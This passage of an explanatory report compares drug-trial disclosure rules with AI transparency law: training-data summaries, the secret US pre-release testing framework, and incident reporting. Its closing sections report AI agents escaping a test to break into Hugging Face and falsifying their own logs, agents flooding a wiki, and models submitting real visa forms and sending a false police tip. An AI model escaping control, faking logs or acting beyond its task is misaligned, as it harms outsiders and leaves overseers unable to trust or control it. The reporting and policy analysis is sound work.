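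Health Canada had already drafted broader rules by then. *Health Canada Ordered to Release Clinical Trial Information to Researcher*, a note from the law firm Bereskin & Parr, describes the April 2018 draft, under which manufacturers would remove personal information before publication. The final regulations took effect in March 2019. Under them, clinical information in a drug application stops being confidential business information once Health Canada has made its final decision. The exceptions are data that the company did not use to support the proposed use of the drug, and descriptions of tests or methods that only the manufacturer uses.

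### Pfizer's vaccine file

American law requires the FDA to disclose more about vaccines than about ordinary drugs. Once the FDA licenses a biological product, its regulations make all the safety and effectiveness data in the file immediately available to the public, except in extraordinary circumstances. The agency licensed Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in August 2021. Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested the file and sued in Texas that September. The group's lawyer, Aaron Siri, was already well known for suits against vaccine requirements. The FDA argued in its *Defendant's Reply Brief in Advance of Scheduling Conference* (2021) that the case was not about the approval or vaccine mandates.

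The dispute was mainly about speed. FDA staff have to read each page for patients' details and trade secrets before releasing it. According to a court ruling summarised by the Department of Justice (2024), the FDA offered about 12,000 pages over several months and 500 pages a month after that. The parties expected 450,000 pages, so the rest would have taken:

(450,000 − 12,000) ÷ 500 = 876 months, or 73 years

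On 6 January 2022 Judge Mark Pittman ordered the FDA to release 55,000 pages every 30 days, which would have completed the release in under nine months. The parties later agreed to change the rate (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2023). The file also turned out to be much longer than expected. In a brief in a second suit, Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency (2023) complained that the FDA had only just disclosed the total, around 1.2 million pages. The FDA finished complying with the first order by December 2023.

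The second suit sought more vaccine files, and the FDA proposed releasing them over at least 23.5 years (Department of Justice, 2023). Judge Pittman again ordered a much faster schedule. According to a Washington ruling summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), the total is about 5.7 million pages, and the FDA has produced 90,000 to 180,000 pages a month since July 2023. The judge in that case accepted that this workload, along with staff cuts, had left the FDA without adequate resources for other requests. A group that sues can therefore get files quickly while other requesters wait longer.

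### Conditions for an open file

| Route | What triggers release | What outsiders can read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, on request | A request, once the agency has decided on the drug | Study reports, with redactions | Slow when requests pile up |
| EU, Policy 0070 | The end of the application | Published clinical reports | The agency can suspend it |
| Canada, 2019 rules | Health Canada's final decision | Published clinical information | Covers only what the company submitted |
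| United States | A request, often followed by a suit | FDA reviews; safety and effectiveness data for licensed vaccines | Most drug study reports stay confidential |

Each of these routes depends on a duty to deposit the records. A freedom-of-information law covers only the records an agency holds, and the rofecoxib case showed that these may not be everything. The law must also presume that the public may see the file, so that the company has to justify each redaction. In the United States, Pfizer's vaccine file opened because a regulation contained that presumption, but the same agency keeps most study reports on ordinary drugs closed. Exceptions for commercial secrets have to be narrow, so that they protect a manufacturing method but don't hide a death rate. Every route in the table keeps the application closed until the regulator has decided, which gives companies a fair degree of secrecy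 while they are most exposed to rivals.

### Thirty days with the model

No American law requires an AI developer to submit a file before it releases a model. The nearest substitute is a voluntary arrangement under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) sets out its terms. The National Security Agency leads a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose with the government. The order states that it does not create a licensing or preclearance requirement, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this.

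OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to a Commerce Department centre for testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Government pressure increased in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, giving it ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's complaint in a later lawsuit. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch in July.

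The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licence in practice. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that a mandatory permit would need a statute, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly block a permit that lacked one. Both may be right, since a company that fears another ninety-minute order may prefer cooperating to winning in court a year later.

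The arrangement has the leverage of drug approval, but the government does not receive a file like the one a drug regulator holds. The order describes access to the model itself, not to the developer's training-data record, its incident log or the results of its own evaluations. Government testers could learn what a model does in their tests but might never learn, for example, that it had failed seven of the company's ten tests. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the records that stay with the developer, and the government's own results come from a classified process.

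The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to deposit files with a regulator. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office when asked. Until then, they keep it, and officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive. So a member of the public who asked the AI Office for a model's file might find that the office had never requested it.

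### Sixty pages, all withheld

In the American case, even the rules for pre-release access are secret. An official told reporters on 3 August that the administration had completed the framework, but that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists what outsiders still could not tell in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

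Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates over executive power, requested the framework in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is deciding, without oversight from Congress or the public, which products may go on sale. The group said it was seeking only the procedures, the participants and the legal authority, not classified benchmarks.

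On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to provide, which lists each withheld record and the reason:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law and the privilege for internal deliberations.
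- A seven-page draft of an executive order is the only record it identifies on legal authority. It cites privilege for this too.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI labs that identify trusted partners. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite a September agreement with the group. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

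Some of the secrecy is defensible. Publishing the test questions would help developers train their models to answer them, and a list of partners with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest foreign spies. But drug regulators also protect secrets, and they still publish the rules for an application. The Texas court had to decide how fast the FDA should release hundreds of thousands of pages from a file, and anyone could look up what that file was required to contain. Protect Democracy is suing for seven pages to find out what the government asks of developers.

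### What a file on a model could contain

Congress could make the 30-day window more like a drug application by requiring developers to deposit records before it opens. For model M, the chatbot for teenagers, the file could contain the training-data record, the results of all ten registered evaluations and the log of incidents during the company's internal use, all of which exist before release. The file could include retrieval logs only from testing, because customers have not yet used the model.

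The public could then have a right to the file after release, as with Canadian drug files, except for dangerous test questions and genuine trade secrets. Developers would object, with some justification, that a training-data record reveals more about how to build a rival model than a study report reveals about how to make a pill. A study report describes an experiment on a finished product, while choosing and processing data are part of making the product. PTC's argument that the whole document is valuable would be more plausible for that record than for the evaluation results. Legislatures could also exempt the file from public-records requests, as California did for developers' incident reports.

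Someone would have to read all the logs before release. An incident log that quotes users' conversations needs at least as much care as a trial report that identifies patients by code. A developer might also update its model several times a year, so an agency that reviewed 500 pages a month, the FDA's preferred rate, would still be reviewing the first version's logs long after the company had retired that version.

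## Disclosure of training data

American drug sponsors must post summary results even if no journal will publish them. The closest duty on AI developers is to publish a summary of a model's training data, which California and the European Union now both require. As with trial results, the summary is due on a date the company can't easily disguise, in this case the day it releases the model, and the company must publish it even if it reflects badly on the company.

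### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians, free or paid, with a few exceptions such as systems built only for national security. Before each release or substantial modification, the developer must post documentation on its own website. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets on twelve topics:

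1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate information about consumers
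9. whether the developer cleaned or processed them, and why
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated

Six of the topics start with "whether", and a developer can answer most of those in one word. The invented training-data record, for example, covers 1.9 million posts from a patients' forum and has no licence on file. The summary could list it as "public websites, including forums", with a "yes" under personal information, and nobody on the forum would recognise it from that description.

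The first summaries published under California's training-data law are general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data that users and human trainers provide, and synthetic data, and puts the total in the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that neither this summary nor Anthropic's names a specific dataset, and expects smaller developers to model their summaries on these two. Such general summaries may well be lawful because, as PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) points out, both companies kept close to the statute's phrase "high-level summary".

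The act names no enforcement agency and sets no fine. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, expect the state to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect those penalties, and they can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money. A novelist would have to show that she lost money because the company didn't tell her it had used her book, which is harder than showing that it used the book. xAI challenged the act in federal court, lost in March 2026 and appealed.

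### The European template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission provides a form for this summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), whereas California provides no form.

| Part of the form | What the developer must state | What it may leave out |
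|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three ranges for each type of content (for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more) | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of content | Who granted them |
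| Other private datasets | Names, if already public | All other names |
| Crawled websites | The crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content | Other domains; individual works |
| User data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the marketed AI models that generated it; a description of any others | Amounts |
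| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or examples written by hired experts | Titles |
| Processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content | Technical details |

The form leaves out documents that a model fetches while answering a question, unless the model learns from them. It therefore does not cover retrieval logs.

A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the developer used. At most 33 text datasets can pass that test, and some notorious ones would fail it. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that several developers have used, would come to about 25 billion tokens if a book averages 130,000. For a developer whose public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens, the threshold is:

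0.03 × 10 trillion = 300 billion tokens

Books3 is less than a tenth of that, so the developer could describe it only as something like "other text collections". A pirate library of five million books would contain 650 billion tokens, and the developer would have to name it unless removing duplicates cut that total by more than half.

The duty to publish a summary of training data has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. If they no longer have some of the information, they may state and justify the gap. This is stricter than HHS's approach to older drug trials, which it tried to exempt. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined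 up to €600 million.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the EU had also asked more than 30 AI companies, including companies that had published no summary, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request gets another, and after that it risks a fine.

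### Apertus, GPT-6 Astra and Phi-4

Developers were slow to use the form. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but did find four from smaller developers and a similar file from Microsoft. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, more than seven months after the model came out and three days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same Dublin research group, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thinks should have one but don't. Drug sponsors similarly rushed to register trials just before the journals' deadline in 2005.

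The group scores each summary on up to 242 points and grades it for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether a reader can find it, follow it and act on it).

Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+. Its developers filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. This was probably easy, since they had trained only on public data and were publishing their methods anyway.

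GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks the top size range for text, images, audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a non-profit's regularly updated archive of the web, but not which version it used. In the field for top domains, it lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". The question about licences has boxes for yes and no, and OpenAI added a third, "Other". The summary also dates the crawled data from about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so somebody else must have collected the earliest pages, but the summary doesn't identify the collector.

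The summary names OpenAI's crawler, which websites can block, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated training data. It also discloses that the company may have trained on people's ChatGPT conversations, depending on their settings. It doesn't mention books, so a novelist who read all seven pages could not tell whether OpenAI had used any novels, including hers.

Microsoft's file on Phi-4 got a D and an F. The company answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so its official summary is not due until 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the file to be that summary.

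The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. Bria, whose image model uses only licensed data, got a B+ and an A for usefulness partly because the form requires little information about licensed data. The scoring also involves judgement. One person scored the first five summaries and a colleague checked the result. Some failings don't depend on the scoring. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by 7 August no developer had listed the websites it crawled, though the form asks for them. The summaries were also hard to find. The researchers came across the dedicated pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral by accident, and OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation.

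Drug sponsors with the most trials were much more likely to report on time, probably because they had staff for the job. With training data, smaller developers did better. Pleias, the Swiss project and OpenLLM France got the best grades, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly got Cs and Ds. The large companies have plenty of lawyers, but they also have more secrets to protect and more people ready to sue them.

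### What the lawsuits found

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* drew on the company's internal records to describe how it got its books. Staff downloaded Books3 in early 2021, at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis that June, and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, knowing the copies were pirated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books lawfully. Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

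Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. The lawyers drew up a list of those books that authors could search. The lawsuit therefore gave authors a way to check individual titles, which neither California nor the EU requires developers to provide. But the list shows only that Anthropic downloaded a book, not which models, if any, it trained on that book.

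Meta's opponents got their first evidence from its own February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, which named Books3 as a source of training data. Richard Kadrey and two other authors cited this when they sued Meta in July. Later that month, Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition might explain the change just as well as the lawsuit does.

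Discovery in *Kadrey v. Meta* went further. Documents that became public in January 2025 showed that employees were uneasy about downloading pirated books on company laptops, and that the team got approval to use Library Genesis after the decision was escalated to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Among other conditions, Meta would not cite the dataset publicly. Like SmithKline Beecham's 1998 plan for its paroxetine data, this was a decision about what outsiders would learn, and no summary would have recorded it. Judge Vince Chhabria refused Meta's request to keep parts of the material sealed, finding that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets. In June 2025 he ruled for Meta on the training, because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books.

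Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents would not be enough, because it doesn't explain why a company chose the data or how anyone could contest the choice. The two book cases support this, since the companies' reasons for choosing the data came out in emails and testimony. But the books' authors still needed the list of titles to claim their money.

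Courts have also let opponents inspect the data itself. In a suit by authors against OpenAI, a 2024 agreement let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts read training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. They could take notes but not copy the data. In the *New York Times*' suit, OpenAI provided virtual machines for searching its data. That November, the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results on one machine, after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the folder names, so the lawyers couldn't use them to show where the articles had been used. OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested and denied that any files were lost. The team reanalysing Study 329 faced similar limits with GSK's remote desktop.

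An inspector also has to decide what counts as a match. Shen and colleagues note that a search for exact strings would miss a paraphrase or a translation. An exact match could still mislead the inspector, because language models can complete passages word for word that never appeared whole in their training data, so a chatbot's ability to recite a page of a novel doesn't prove that the novel was in that data.

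### Three gaps, from food labels to drugs

Shen and colleagues argue that policymakers make three mistakes about data disclosure. They compare it with American nutrition labels, which inspired many of the proposals, rather than with drug trials. The record of drug-trial disclosure is a useful test because it is long and researchers have measured it.

They call the first mistake the specification gap, a mismatch between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. They sort disclosures into descriptions of the data and access to it. Access can mean answering whether a particular document was in the training set, showing a sample, or handing over everything. A description is enough for someone who wants to avoid models trained on personal data. An author who wants to know whether her book was used needs a yes-or-no answer, which no current law requires. Someone checking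 whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole set.

In drug trials, the detail that disclosure needs depends on its purpose. Zarin and Tse concluded that in Study 329 the patients' forms were needed only to detect the mislabelled events. Drug laws have a narrower purpose, publishing every planned outcome, and the results tables they require are designed for that. California requires AI developers to disclose information on twelve topics. These touch on copyright, privacy and data quality, but the information required is not enough to settle a question about any of the three.

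The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies are required to do and what anyone makes them do. In food, the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, although 48 percent of the products it sampled in 1994 misstated their vitamin A and C content. Drug companies have complied more than this gap would predict. The FDA's public list shows no fines for missing trial results either, yet most of the trials that were due to report eventually had some results. Letters and public rankings seem to have helped, and both depend on a registry that shows which results are missing.

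The impact gap arises when a company discloses accurately but nobody's behaviour changes. Shen and colleagues point out that consumers can't easily shop for a model with better data when most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also adapt to a rule in unhelpful ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, some manufacturers added sesame to their products and declared it because that was easier than keeping it out. An AI developer can similarly state that its data may include copyrighted works, which is true of nearly every large model and helps no particular author.

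This argument is weaker for drugs, where few patients read the registry. The readers who mattered were reviewers, such as the teams that recalculated the benefits of antidepressants and Tamiflu, and doctors could act on their findings by prescribing something else. Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for intermediaries like these reviewers. The grades from Dublin show that AI has intermediaries too, but so far they have had to grade the paperwork because they have no data to recalculate.

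### Checking a summary

Turner's team could find what the journals had left out because the FDA held a fuller list of the same trials. Training-data summaries have no such list to be checked against. Outsiders can see when a released model has no summary, which is how the Dublin group counted 46. But if a developer leaves a dataset out of a published summary, nobody outside the company can tell, because no register lists the data used in each training run, as a registered protocol records the plan for a drug trial.

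There is also no agreed unit for reporting training data, whereas two drug companies that report the same trial outcome mean the same thing. The European form defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection and forbids splitting one to get under the 3 percent threshold. This definition works for collections packaged by others but much less well for text that a company gathered and merged itself. California leaves "data point" loose enough that a developer could count Books3 as 196,640 books or as 25 billion tokens.

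Nobody checks accuracy either. Staff at the National Library of Medicine send back a results table if an outcome lacks a unit. The AI Office may check that a developer has filled in the form correctly and demand changes, which could deal with OpenAI's third box, but the European Commission has ruled out checking whether specific works were in the training data. California has neither check. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues from the layout and style of the company's AB 2013 document that a chatbot wrote it. If so, Anthropic may not have taken the task seriously, but that doesn't show that any statement in the document is false.

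### Names, hashes and audits

The easiest improvement would be to require developers to disclose the exact name and version of every dataset they use. Each Common Crawl release has its own identifier and a public index, so a website's owner could check whether the named release contained her pages. She still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered them out. Any competent training-data record already includes dataset names and versions, and publishing them would take a few hours.

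A rule could also require developers to record a hash of every file at the time of training, so that a court could later confirm that the files a developer produced were the ones it used. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes. One processor core could hash that in about 11 hours at a gigabyte a second, and storing a copy of the text would cost roughly $1,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Video would cost far more to store. Hashing each file separately would also let the developer delete one person's data on request and still verify the remaining files. In *Bartz*, for example, the settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files.

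Hashes can't show that the list is complete. To check that, an independent auditor would have to compare the inventory with the files that the training software actually loaded, take samples, and publish a statement on whether the public summary matches. This might take specialists several weeks for a large model, and a developer that releases a new one every few months would need them almost continuously. The auditor would also learn the exact mix of sources, which the Commission left off its form because it considered the mix a trade secret. Open Future had proposed a stricter form, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for replacing precise sizes and composition with broad ranges.

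Authors would gain most from a right to ask about their own work. The Commission recommends a limited, voluntary version, in which developers tell rights holders on request whether they trained on material from a particular website. California's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners sue a developer that did not give them a list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. OpenAI opposes a duty to tell copyright holders whether their works are in its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The searchable list in *Bartz* suggests that the task is feasible for books, which have titles and standard numbers that forum posts lack.

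The main expense of disclosure for developers would be lawsuits. Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book after its sources became known, whereas a developer that publishes an evasive summary in California risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues think a company might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. A legislature could reduce that incentive by raising the penalty or by letting developers give the full inventory to a regulator in confidence. Confidential disclosure has the same weakness as the FDA's antidepressant files, which were complete but did not reach the doctors who relied on journals.

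## Incident reports from AI developers

Most disclosure deadlines follow planned events, such as a trial's last visit or a model's release. Accidents are unplanned, so drug law has separate rules for them, which give companies days instead of a year to report. Legislatures have begun to write similar rules for AI developers. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times, which gave those rules an early test.

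### Drug reactions: seven days or fifteen

Suppose a 16-year-old in the tarvoxine trial goes into hospital with liver damage. The doctor running that trial site must tell the manufacturer immediately. The manufacturer then decides whether the reaction is serious, whether it is unexpected, and whether any evidence beyond the timing suggests that the drug caused it. Under US rules, a reaction is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect or a medical event of similar weight. It is unexpected if the company's brochure for trial doctors does not mention it. If all three are true, the company has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug. If the patient died or nearly died, it has seven days to tell the FDA.

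Once a drug is on sale, the manufacturer must report within 15 days any serious event that the drug's label doesn't list, whether or not anyone thinks the drug caused it. It reports the remaining events in batches, every three months for the first three years and yearly after that. Doctors and patients can also report events directly to the FDA. The agency removes patients' names and puts the reports in a public database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which holds tens of millions of them.

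The database does not record how many people took a drug, so nobody can use it to calculate the drug's risk. Researchers instead compare the proportion of reports that mention a given side effect. If 40 of 2,000 reports on tarvoxine (2 percent) mentioned liver failure, compared with 0.4 percent of reports on other antidepressants, the ratio would be 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. That would not prove that tarvoxine causes liver failure, but it would justify a proper study.

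The database is also incomplete. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting in 2006, and in the median study 94 percent of drug reactions were never reported. American law requires manufacturers to report reactions but makes reporting voluntary for doctors, who are busy and often unsure what caused a symptom.

Drug trials produce too many uninformative reports. When FDA staff audited 160 urgent reports from cancer trials, they judged only 22 informative. Companies had been sending in almost anything that might count, since nobody is penalized for reporting too much.

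### Five sets of AI rules

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident". According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
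- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The statutory text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

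| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life or limb | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | $1 million per violation |
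| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same definition | 72 hours; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk to life or limb | A new state office; police or another safety agency for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office and national authorities | Reports go to authorities, not the public | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
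| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill, June 2026) | Dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents, above thresholds to be set | 7 days from discovery | Commerce Department | Congressional leaders would hear of the worst cases within 48 hours | None in force |
| Federal process, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | "Immediately" | Federal agencies | Reports go to agencies | None fixed by statute |

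The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. In the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't wait for its investigation to end before it starts counting. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that an Illinois law also taking effect in 2027 sets the same 72-hour limit. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that New York's fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must report too.

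The EU's deadlines come from a code of practice, which developers sign to show they comply with the AI Act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the event.

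No federal law in the United States clearly requires AI developers to report incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill would require such reports, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), but it would let the Commerce Department choose the models and thresholds after consulting developers. Another bill from the summer of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would combine incident reporting with limits on state law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes those limits as covering three specific functions, much narrower than the limits in an earlier version.

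In October the White House acted without Congress when its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes in detail.

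The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. This includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but not cases in which an outsider tricked the model. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions are much broader than any in the state laws, and they are the only ones that officials wrote after seeing what happened that summer.

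### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI said they had accessed a limited amount of private data.

State officials said California's 15-day rule did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office later told the site that the law was never meant to cover every security breach involving an AI developer.

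Most of that reading is easy to follow, since nobody died or was injured, nobody stole OpenAI's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause is harder to dismiss, because an agent that falsifies its activity log is plainly deceiving its developer. The statute excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability. The remaining question was whether the episode showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and the state accepted the argument that it did not.

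Amendments created the gap. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists a change that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that lawmakers had weakened a duty to report hacking when no physical harm occurs. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress at the time, and the earlier bill was never tested in a real case.

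In Europe OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation, but that the company may not have been required to notify it at all. The break-in caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, so it fits the act's list of serious incidents poorly. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for the broader reading because EU courts interpret a provision by its purpose as well as its wording, and this one is meant to tell the government about risks that only the companies can see. Another difficulty is that the break-in came shortly before 2 August, when the AI Office gained its power to enforce the rules.

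Other American laws covered little of this. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. Neither rule addresses what a model did. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the break-in, so the state may still obtain records that its reporting law did not require.

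### Seventeen thousand posts and twenty visa forms

On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there by AI agents and reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not told the public. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

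OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and issued the notices that go with one. It had treated the wiki as a research finding about misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developer intended. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the EU code, so it did have a reporting standard, but concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. SB 53 did not cover the wiki either.

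Anthropic made similar disclosures in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

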